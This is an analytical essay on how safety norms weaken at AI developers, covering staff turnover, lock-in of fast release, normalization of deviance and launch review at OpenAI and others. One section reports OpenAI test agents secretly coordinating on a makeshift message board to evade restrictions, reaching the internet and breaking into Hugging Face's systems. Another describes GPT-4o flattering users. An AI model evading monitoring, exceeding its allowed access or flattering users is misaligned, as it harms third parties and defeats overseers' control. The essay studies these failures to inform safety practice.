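### How quickly hiring dilutes a norm

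As a hypothetical example, suppose a company doubles its headcount every year and 15% of its staff leave each year, regardless of how long they have worked there. If it starts a year with 100 people, it ends with 200, of whom 85 were there at the start. So 42.5% of staff have been there for at least a year, but only 18% for at least two years and 8% for at least three.

Now let p be the share of staff who hold some norm, such as delaying a launch when the testers find something they cannot explain. Let b be the share of new hires who bring the norm with them. The others learn it from colleagues with probability cp, where c measures how well the company teaches and p enters because people can learn only from those who hold the norm. If nobody who holds the norm gives it up, then:

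next year's p = 0.425p + 0.575[b + (1 − b)cp]

The table starts with a company in which everyone holds the norm.

| Share of staff holding the norm | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hires bring it, strong teaching (b = 0, c = 0.9) | 94% | 84% | 74% | 0% |
| No hires bring it, weak teaching (b = 0, c = 0.5) | 71% | 36% | 18% | 0% |
| Half of hires bring it, weak teaching (b = 0.5, c = 0.5) | 86% | 73% | 69% | 67% |

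Even if teaching reaches nine people in ten, a quarter of the company will lack the norm after five years, because each new group learns from one in which slightly fewer people hold it. Recruitment has a larger effect. If even half of new hires already hold the norm, weak teaching is enough to keep it at two-thirds of the company.

The long-run share of staff who hold the norm is b / (1 − (1 − b)c), which contains neither the growth rate nor the departure rate. Fast growth only brings the company to that level sooner. With weak teaching and no help from recruitment, 68% of staff would still hold the norm after five years in a company that merely replaced its leavers, compared with 18% in the company that doubles. Slower growth gives the company more time to notice the decline and respond.

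In practice, growth would also affect b and c. The doubling company has about 1.35 newcomers to teach for every employee who stayed, and managers filling that many jobs cannot be very selective.

The calculation also treats all employees alike, although one person with the authority to stop a launch matters more than many who want to stop it but can't. If a single executive is responsible for the norm, its survival depends on how often that job changes hands. If each successor has a 90% chance of keeping the norm, it has a 73% chance of surviving three handovers, regardless of the company's size. But it can end suddenly if one successor drops it, whereas a norm that many people hold fades slowly and visibly.

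### Growth at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has grown faster than the company in the example. It went from seven people to more than 5,000 in a little under six years, roughly tripling every year on average. Steady tripling, with 15% of staff leaving each year, would leave 28% of staff with at least a year's service and 2% with at least three. The real shares are probably higher, because a company of seven can triple much more easily than a company of 2,000. Still, people with three years at Anthropic are likely to be a small minority.

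According to Nolan, three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic say it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. Anthropic told her that it remains true to its vision and wants AI companies to compete on safety. Neither statement shows how many of the 5,000 would delay a launch.

OpenAI's growth was close to this example for at least one year. The company had about 770 employees in November 2023 and about 1,700 in October 2024. Even if nobody had left, only about 45% of the later staff would have been there eleven months earlier. If 15% of the earlier staff had left, the figure would be about 39%.

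Some groups left much faster than 15% a year. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024, co-wrote four papers in 2019 and 2020 that listed 29 names from the company, possibly counting some people twice. By October 2024, five remained at OpenAI. If 15% had left each year, about 13 would have remained after five years. The group had studied questions such as the social effects of releasing language models, so they were among the people best able to explain the reasons for OpenAI's first release decisions. Several took that knowledge to Anthropic.

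### Three teams that OpenAI dissolved

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of its computing power, which the team reportedly never received. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the team, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) partly supports this, reporting that some remaining members moved to teams where they could pursue similar projects.

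The AGI Readiness team lasted until October 2024. It advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Brundage, its senior adviser, resigned and wrote that OpenAI, other leading developers and the world were not ready, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He wanted to work independently and found OpenAI's limits on what he could publish too tight, although he thought some limits were reasonable. OpenAI offered to support his future work. It moved the team's economists under its new chief economist and spread the other members among several teams.

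Some of Brundage's projects went to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam that was supposed to help staff and the public understand OpenAI's mission. In February 2026, about 16 months later, OpenAI dissolved that team too. It made Achiam chief futurist, moved the handful of other members elsewhere and described the change as a routine reorganization for a fast-moving company.

None of the three teams appears to have had the power to stop a launch. Superalignment did research, AGI Readiness gave advice, and Mission Alignment mainly explained the company's purpose. Dissolving them may still have reduced the evidence that reached decision-makers, and it scattered people who had been able to raise objections as a group.

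A practice can also adapt, as one did in a workplace Goodman and Dean describe. At first, every crew member briefed a counterpart on the next shift. In the second year they did so only when production had gone wrong, and later each crew sent one representative. Information could still pass between shifts whenever someone needed it, although the practice looked much weaker.

OpenAI could make a similar case for its former teams, but it would have to show that the reassigned researchers kept their time, computing power and access to executives. It has published little about this. The transfers themselves also cause problems, because a researcher who joins a product team gets a new manager and new deadlines, and after a second move there may be nobody left who remembers what the work was for.

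### Who left, and why

The departures at OpenAI in 2024 went well beyond team leaders. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, told Goldman that about 30 people had been working on the safety of future general AI and that only about 16 were left by August. John Schulman, a co-founder, was among those who had left. Kokotajlo thought people had not coordinated but were "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products and those who worried about general AI lost influence. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing the most capable and safest systems.

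Kokotajlo's figures and OpenAI's headcount allow a rough comparison of the effects of growth and departures. Thirty people are about 3.9% of a company of 770. Growth to 1,700 would have cut their share to 1.8% even if nobody had resigned, and the resignations brought it down to 0.9%. Growth therefore reduced the group's share by a slightly larger factor than the resignations did, though it attracted far less attention. The dates do not match exactly, and Kokotajlo seems to have counted those who remained, not any replacements. He also left out staff who worked on the safety of existing models.

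Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone on his list, and their reasons for leaving varied. Schulman said he wanted to focus on alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend) and that OpenAI had supported it. He joined Anthropic, as Leike had.

An employee's silence on leaving is also hard to interpret. For at least five years, until May 2024, OpenAI required its departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned, so a quiet exit revealed almost nothing about what the person thought. Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public.

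OpenAI also fired two researchers who had worked on superalignment, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner has said that the document he shared contained nothing sensitive and that a memo to the board about weak security had counted against him. In January 2026 the company fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president for product policy who had objected to a planned adult mode for ChatGPT. OpenAI said the decision was unrelated to any issue she had raised, and she has denied the misconduct it alleged. Outsiders cannot tell who is right in either dispute, but the firings may make colleagues more cautious about objecting. That would weaken a practice that depends on objections, even if the written policy stayed the same.

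A month later, Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within a week. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because of its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She objected to the company's business model, and OpenAI could fully resolve that objection without changing how it tests its models.

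The most prominent departure from Anthropic came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned over what he considered irresponsible development. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he worried about unsafe practices and about people underestimating what AI can do. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Coxon gave up his equity to leave, which is good evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence about which corners Anthropic had cut, because a researcher sees only part of a company of 5,000 and his explanation would apply to any developer in a race.

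Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger stayed, so a count of resignations would include Coxon but not him, although the two seem to have agreed about the danger. To tell whether Coxon's departure weakened a particular practice, one would need to know what he did before a launch, who does it now, and whether that person has as much time and influence as he had.

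## How repeated success fixes a way of working

Turnover tends to weaken a practice, but repeated success can strengthen it until a company finds it hard to work any other way. This helps safety if the company succeeded by testing carefully. If it succeeded by launching quickly and fixing problems afterwards, each successful launch makes the next quick one more attractive, even when luck played a part.

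### Arthur's model of increasing returns

In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur published a model of two technologies, A and B, that compete for users. Each becomes more useful as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks whichever technology pays more at that moment:

payoff = starting value + (gain per earlier adoption × number of earlier adoptions)

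Half of the arrivals naturally prefer technology A and half prefer technology B. At first they all follow their own taste, and the lead passes back and forth. Suppose the people who prefer B value it 5 points above A at the start, and each adoption of a technology adds half a point to its value. If by chance enough people who prefer A arrive early to give it a lead of more than ten adoptions, even those who prefer B will value A more, and everyone will choose A from then on.

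Arthur proved that one technology will eventually take over, but nobody can tell at the start which one, because that depends on the order in which a few early adopters arrive. If technologies gained nothing from each adoption, the effects of that order would average out and each technology would keep about half of the users.

The technology that wins may not be the better one. In one of Arthur's examples, everyone has the same tastes. A is worth 10 at the start and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B is worth only 4 but gains 0.3. The first person picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second person, and everyone after that picks A too. If the first 30 people had picked B instead, it would have been worth 13, the same as A after 30 adoptions, and would have pulled ahead from there, but nobody has a reason to pick B first.

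The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that markets should rarely get stuck with a worse technology. The owner of a much better one can profit by paying early users to adopt it, so the worse one persists only when nobody foresees the gain or nobody can collect it. Both conditions are plausible for safety testing. Its benefits are hard to foresee, and when a test prevents harm to outsiders, most of the benefit goes to people who pay the developer nothing.

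### The phases of lock-in

The users Arthur describes are strangers who each choose once, but a company makes the same choice repeatedly and keeps the gains itself. In 2009 the management scholars Jörg Sydow, Georg Schreyögg and Jochen Koch adapted Arthur's idea to organizations and divided the process into three phases.

In the preformation phase, managers can still choose among many ways of working, though the company's history already favors some of them. An imprint from the founding would influence their choice at this stage. The phase ends with what Sydow and his colleagues call a critical juncture, a decision or accident that may look minor at the time but sets off a feedback loop. During the formation phase that follows, one way of working spreads and the alternatives lose their appeal, although a determined manager could still reverse course. In the last phase, lock-in, the company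 is still not completely rigid, because people interpret and bend rules, but they vary the established pattern only within narrow limits.

Sydow and his colleagues name four feedbacks that can drive this process:

- Coordination: people work together more easily when they all follow the same procedure, so anyone who departs from it makes trouble for the rest.
- Complementarity: practices that fit together make one another more valuable. A company that launches often gets more use out of a team that watches for misuse, and having that team makes frequent launches easier.
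- Learning: staff get better at what they do repeatedly, while the skills they would need for an alternative stay undeveloped.
- Expectations: people adopt what they think others will adopt. An engineer prepares for a quick launch because she expects her colleagues to, and when they see her preparing, they expect one too.

All four feedbacks respond to how often a company uses a practice, and none of them requires the practice to be safe.

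### Why a clean record is weak evidence

Suppose an AI developer can handle a launch in two ways. It can test extensively beforehand, which earns 10 points plus 0.5 for each earlier launch it handled that way. Or it can release early and fix problems as they appear, which earns 8 points plus 1 for each earlier launch of that kind. The numbers are illustrative, and the points stand for whatever the company values, such as revenue and experience.

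At the first launch, testing has a higher return than early release. But suppose deadlines force the company to release early three times. At the fourth launch, early release returns 11 and testing still returns 10, so managers choose early release even when no deadline forces them to. After 20 early releases, the returns are 28 for early release and 10 for testing.

So far the company has made no mistake, since 20 early releases bring in 350 points, compared with 295 for 20 extensively tested ones. But if each early release also carries a 1% chance of a failure that loses 5,000 points and that testing would have prevented, the expected loss is 50 points per launch, well above the advantage of 18. Yet the company has an 82% chance of getting through 20 launches without such a failure, in which case its managers will have seen only the advantage of releasing early.

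| Early releases so far | Payoff of testing | Payoff of early release | Advantage of early release | Chance of no severe failure so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | −2 | 100% |
| 3 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 90% |
| 20 | 10 | 28 | 18 | 82% |
| 52 | 10 | 60 | 50 | 59% |

In the bottom row, the everyday advantage has grown as large as the expected loss. If the risk and cost of failure never changed, early release would be the better choice for later launches, so the example does not show that early release is always wrong. Real testing also misses some problems. After 20 launches, returning to testing for the next one would be worthwhile only if it removed more than 36% of the risk.

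A clean record should change the managers' minds very little. Suppose they start out thinking the risk of a severe failure is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1% per launch. After 20 launches without one, they should still give the 1% figure a 45% chance, which leaves an expected loss of about 25 points. To rule out a 1% risk with 95% confidence, they would need about 300 clean launches, all of models similar enough for the early launches to count as evidence about the latest.

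If one launch in three exposes a minor fault, a company will learn a lot about minor faults over 20 launches, and its staff will have good reason to trust their method of fixing them. But they risk extending that trust to kinds of failure they have never seen.

### OpenAI's iterative deployment

OpenAI developed its policy of iterative deployment gradually. After the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, it kept GPT-3 on its own computers, arguing that this would let it widen access step by step and cut off users who caused harm. By November 2022, OpenAI was calling this approach iterative deployment, and it presented ChatGPT as the latest step in deploying increasingly safe and useful systems.

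OpenAI restated the policy in March 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive at a single moment, when AI would suddenly go from solving toy problems to changing the world. A developer that expects such a jump can only practice for it by treating current systems more cautiously than seems necessary, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The company now expected a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, so it could learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

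The feedbacks that Sydow and his colleagues describe are easy to recognize at OpenAI, though nobody appears to have measured them there. Outside developers built products on OpenAI's models, so they and the company's own teams had to plan around the same launches. Subscriptions helped pay for larger models, which gave subscribers a reason to stay. Staff gained years of practice adjusting a model that people were already using. Customers came to expect frequent new models and to depend on old ones. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. Iterative deployment relies partly on withdrawing models to correct problems, which becomes harder as more people depend on them.

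OpenAI nevertheless has a strong case for releasing models in steps. Millions of users will try things that no tester thought of. People who have used a weak model know better what to expect from a strong one, and schools, employers and legislators can adjust while mistakes do less harm. A developer that kept its models private for years would eventually have to release a far more capable one to a public that had never used the earlier ones.

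OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed but that appeared during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The company paused access, built new tests based on the failures, improved the model's behavior on long tasks and added monitoring that covers whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that the experience supported iterative deployment.

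That is good evidence that tests are incomplete, but weaker evidence for releasing a model to the public, because OpenAI found these faults in-house and could switch the model off without affecting customers. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz similarly distinguishes closed from open deployment, and thinks a developer can responsibly be far more aggressive with the closed kind. He accepts iterative deployment for current models, provided that developers also use it to learn when to stop. But he points out that ChatGPT changed OpenAI too, by bringing in capital and attention and helping to turn it into a product company. He adds that a habit of releasing models as soon as they are ready affects later decisions. A company in that position may find it hard to recognize when to stop.

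Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI a few months before the 2025 statement, thought it shifted the burden of proof. Fortune (2025) reports that he accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2 and thought the new text tilted toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The version that thezvi quotes described OpenAI's earlier caution as "disproportionate" to the apparent power of its systems, but OpenAI's page now uses the milder word "outsized". The arithmetic of rare failures supports Brundage's concern, because a developer facing a 1% risk at each launch will usually get through 20 launches without a failure, and so without incontrovertible evidence of the risk.

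### Normalization of deviance

A similar reversal of the burden of proof preceded the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the history of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The designers had expected that hot gas would never damage the rings, but engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied it, concluded that the seal still had an adequate safety margin and recommended flying again. As later flights came back with more damage, they repeated the analysis and came to consider a wider range of damage acceptable.

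Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, meaning that people gradually accept departures from a safety standard because earlier departures caused no disaster. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold. NASA managers challenged them to show that it was dangerous. The engineers had accepted similar damage in earlier reports, which weakened their argument, and Thiokol's managers overruled them.

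Vaughan concluded that the managers had followed NASA's procedures and sincerely believed the launch was safe, not that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule, as many people had assumed. The managers' belief rested partly on 24 flights without a disaster. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it near 1 in 100,000. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 successful flights in a row was still 79%, so the record gave hardly any reason to prefer the managers' figure.

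In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's account to AI developers, in what they believe is the first sustained attempt to do so. They take four mechanisms from research on disasters. Production pressure makes safety work look like delay, and people who urge caution come to bear the burden of proof. Prior success gives managers false assurance, so they treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. Structural secrecy arises when the ordinary division of labor keeps warnings from people with the authority to act on them. Independent oversight erodes as regulators grow closer to the companies they regulate.

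All four have plausible counterparts at AI developers. When a model passes its tests and then causes no visible harm, the developer may count this in favor of both the model and the tests, which makes it harder to argue for stricter tests next time. Red-teamers may document a problem without the authority to change the outcome. Developers also write and enforce many of the policies that are supposed to restrain them. Barkett and colleagues compare this to the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the regulator.

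*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the same aircraft needed little further scrutiny because it had worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways, which Boeing did not explain to pilots, and two of the new planes crashed. An AI developer makes the same kind of argument if it relies on its last model's record when the next model can do much more.

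It is uncertain how much of this has happened at AI developers. Barkett and colleagues chose their historical cases because investigators had documented those disasters thoroughly, so the cases show how drift can lead to failure but not how often it does. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in industries such as aviation, healthcare and rail, though researchers who want to apply Vaughan's idea will tend to choose places where it fits. They admit that resignations and revised safety policies could equally be signs of a company learning under difficult conditions. To tell the difference, they suggest checking whether each revision followed new safety information, which would point to learning, or a competitor's move, which would point to normalization.

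The concept of deviance is also hard to apply here because it requires a standard to deviate from. NASA's engineers had one, since the design allowed for no damage to the O-rings. Under iterative deployment, developers expect faults to appear after release, so finding one is not a departure from the plan. Barkett and colleagues reply that in an industry without mature standards, common practice becomes the standard, even if a more experienced industry would consider it reckless. If they are right, outsiders can't identify drift at an AI developer simply by comparing its practices with its own rules.

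### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model set up to carry out tasks on a computer by itself. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's decisions comes from the company's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on August 26, 2026. The security company CrowdStrike was among the outside advisers who helped check the findings, and two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate report on the models' behavior.

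The earliest known warning came in late May, more than seven weeks before OpenAI understood what was happening. An internal team saw an agent using a makeshift message board and gaining access to the internet, both of which violated the company's restrictions. This information did not reach the leaders who had to deal with the next warning.

On July 4, the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Its security team closed a known weakness, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the agents' message board. The company then restarted its cybersecurity tests without understanding that agents had been working together to evade their restrictions. By July 8 the agents had set up a new message board, and by July 11 they were running commands on Hugging Face's computers.

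Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own alarm did not go off until July 19, and its investigators connected the two events on July 20. By coincidence, OpenAI published its account of how internal use had reinforced the value of iterative deployment that same day. It disclosed its role in the breach on July 21.

OpenAI already had monitoring that might have prevented the breach. Automated monitors read the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs and in most internal coding work, but the company had not switched them on for these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It had also left out several protections it gives to customers. In follow-up tests, adding the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could make attempts to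 compromise computer systems more than 100 times rarer. Years of releasing products may have taught the company to concentrate its safeguards on what it released. OpenAI's more immediate explanation is that it ran the tests with fewer safeguards to find out what the models could do.

The incident fits structural secrecy better than normalization of deviance. At NASA, the people responsible for the boosters knew about the damage and repeatedly accepted it. At OpenAI, one team had seen a warning sign, but the people who restarted the tests did not know about it. Their decision still resembled those Vaughan describes, because they repaired the visible fault and resumed work before anyone had established what it meant. The incident also shows a weakness in the earlier payoff example, which treated testing as the safe option. These agents did their damage during a test, so more testing under the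 same conditions would have increased the risk.

Outsiders pressed OpenAI to explain itself. Fortune (2026) reports that its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on July 23, and that the next day the company promised a technical report after a review overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defenses. The technical report appeared a month later, alongside OpenAI's summary.

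OpenAI's repairs went well beyond the original fault. The company paused part of the training of its latest models intended for release, moved staff to security and safety, and still had its largest planned training run of this kind on hold in late August. It now requires monitoring in all training and tests that let its more capable models use software tools. It is also writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most serious alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The default when they are unsure is therefore to pause, the reverse of what happened at NASA.

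These changes look like learning by the test Barkett and colleagues propose, because they followed new information about safety. They also delayed research substantially, which a company in complete lock-in would have been unlikely to accept. But OpenAI made the changes only after its agents had broken into another company.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in early October after three and a half years. In an essay for *The Atlantic* explaining why, he praised his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices and wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error". He had watched that method work many times, since he was responsible for the safety reports on a dozen launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

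华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a dramatic Chinese account of Robinson's essay, reports his objection that a method based on trial and error guarantees periodic failures. A company that learns by making errors has to keep making them. This was acceptable while the errors were small, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that Robinson argued the stakes grow with the technology's capabilities, citing the escape of OpenAI's agents during testing as an example.

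In the payoff example, the loss from a failure was constant, and the everyday advantage of early release eventually caught up with the expected loss. If the loss from a failure instead doubles every ten launches, the expected loss rises from 50 points to 200 after 20 launches, while the advantage is still only 18 and never catches up. OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment therefore depends on failures staying small enough to learn from, and Robinson thinks they will not.

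He doubted that OpenAI's first repairs were enough. According to 华尔街见闻's retelling, the company's defenses failed again soon after it strengthened them. A monitor raised the alarm, but the model did not shut down automatically, and it took two and a half hours for someone to stop the training run by hand. If the 30-minute rule already applied and covered that alert, the response took five times as long as the rule allowed.

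Robinson wanted AI developers to run more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with slow planning and layers of backup, so that no single human mistake could lead to disaster. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or preventing reactor meltdowns. The learning feedback would produce this lack of experience, because a company that succeeds by releasing systems and then correcting them hires and trains people who are good at that. After ten years, it may have few staff who know how to work any other way.

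Such experience is valuable, but an organization that has it can still drift. Barkett and colleagues examine, among other disasters, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where, as they read it, operators had become used to handling small faults with informal workarounds. Robinson could answer that the plant's containment building kept in most of the radioactive material, which is the purpose of a backup. AI developers have no equally dependable containment, as OpenAI learned in July. Robinson therefore also called for new science to keep autonomous agents under control, and he did not think new rules would be enough. A week later, he told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

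*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving the live monitoring of its models. Robinson could welcome these measures and still object that they leave trial and error in place. OpenAI also said it was making sure that its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. This goes further because it would limit how large a failure could become. That same week, OpenAI had shelved the launch of a model that failed the company's own safety tests. But to keep the promise, someone at OpenAI must judge, before a failure reveals it, how much capability the company can safely manage, and a record of successful launches will be of little help in making that judgment.

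## Release review: who can stop a launch

OpenAI could shelve that model because someone there had evidence against it and the authority to stop its release. The company has not named that person, and AI developers generally publish more about their tests than about who decides what to do with the results. It helps to divide a release review into six parts: the trigger, the evidence, the advisers, the decision-maker, the appeal and the time allowed.

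A trigger, such as a new model or a test score above some limit, obliges a company to hold a review. Reviewers then collect evidence, mostly from tests and red-teaming, and advisers recommend what to do. In a small company the advisers may also decide, but a large one usually leaves the decision to an executive. Someone who loses the argument may be able to appeal, for instance to the board. Nobody needed to appeal at the imaginary company's Thursday meeting because everyone who could have heard an appeal was there.

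What triggers a review and how much time it allows matter more than they may seem to. If colleagues class a launch as a minor update, it never reaches the decision-maker, so she can't stop it, however strict she is. And once managers have announced a launch date, a tester who needs another week has to ask them to go back on it.

### From GPT-3 applications to a joint safety board

OpenAI's first regular reviews were of its customers' products. When it began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, developers had to apply, and anyone who built a product on the model needed OpenAI's approval before opening it to the public. Staff judged each case separately. It was clear when a review was required, and a refusal did OpenAI little harm because it delayed someone else's launch.

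The game designer Jason Rohrer received one of these refusals in 2021. He ran a chatbot service that a customer had used to simulate his own dead fiancée, and he asked OpenAI to let him serve more people. OpenAI wanted tighter limits on the chatbots and automatic monitoring of conversations. Rohrer would not agree, and the company cut off his access. He could argue with the reviewers but had nobody else to appeal to.

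Case-by-case approval could not keep up with demand. OpenAI ended the waiting list in November 2021 and dropped the approval requirement in March 2023, saying that better automated monitoring had made this possible. Monitoring covers far more products than staff could review, but it works only once people are using them. The check therefore moved from before the launch to after it, which is consistent with OpenAI's commitment to iterative deployment.

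OpenAI and Microsoft had created a Deployment Safety Board, with members from both companies, to review major new models before public release. In India in late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine that used an early form of GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* in 2024 that the board had not approved the test. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then accepted his account.

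Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) describes similar disputes inside OpenAI. Sam Altman told the company's directors that the joint board had approved three new features of GPT-4, but the paperwork that director Helen Toner requested showed approval for only one. In 2023, Altman told Mira Murati that the legal department did not think GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version, needed the board's review, but the company's top lawyer told her he had not given that advice. Toner has also said that she and the other directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

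Most of these disputes were about whether a trial in one country, an extra feature or a cheaper version counted as a release and so needed the joint board's review. If it didn't count, it could go ahead without anyone having to overrule the board.

At Microsoft, the Office of Responsible AI has reviewed sensitive uses of AI since 2019 and had received about 900 cases by the end of 2023. Even so, when Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, the chatbot insulted some users and told one that it loved them. Within ten days, the company limited conversations to five turns. A user in India had complained on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022 about a rude chatbot called Sydney, a name the Bing chatbot also used for itself. Microsoft therefore had a warning more than two months before the launch, though there is no public sign that the people who approved the launch saw the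 complaint.

### The Safety Advisory Group and two versions of GPT-4o

In December 2023, a month after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman, the company published its first safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The framework created a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff, who review evidence of a model's dangerous capabilities and recommend what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. This separates advising from deciding more sharply than the joint board did, and the person who decides is also responsible for revenue.

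The route of appeal became stronger in September 2024, when OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee with the power to delay a launch. The Verge Today noted that Altman was no longer a member and compared the committee to Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta on some content questions. Unlike the Oversight Board, which has no Meta directors among its members, OpenAI's committee consisted entirely of the company's own directors. OpenAI does not appear to have published any case in which the committee overruled the chief executive.

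The advisory group's first big test came with GPT-4o in May 2024. According to *The Washington Post*, OpenAI compressed testing for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a mid-May launch date, and invited staff to the launch party before the testing was complete. A member of the team responsible for the testing said that a week had been enough to finish it but was not the best way to do it. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful. The review had a trigger, evidence, advisers and a decision-maker, but so little time that a serious doubt would have meant delaying the launch.

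A year later, the review failed in a different way. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The model praised poor ideas and encouraged some users who described stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and finished about a day later.

OpenAI's account of the episode, published on May 2, is unusually candid about the decision. OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and people in small trials preferred the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It launched the new version because of the users' reactions and later called that the wrong choice. The people who decided had heard the testers' warning, but they had only impressions to weigh against measured results.

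OpenAI then promised to begin treating problems of behavior, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the trials with users looked good. It also planned an optional trial phase for some users before launch, and said it would announce even subtle updates.

OpenAI could correct its mistake within days because the model ran on its own computers. In July 2025, however, it was about to publish a model's weights. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) records that OpenAI postponed the release indefinitely for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and that Altman pointed out that nobody can retract weights after publication. Staff trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, and the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results. OpenAI released the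 weights on August 5, less than four weeks after the postponement.

### The pauses and the canceled launch of 2026

Until 2026, these reviews mostly concerned what the public could use. The breach at Hugging Face in July showed that a model could do damage before anyone proposed to release it, and over the next few months OpenAI extended the review to cover training.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security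 requirements.

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level, so the rule appears to have worked as intended.

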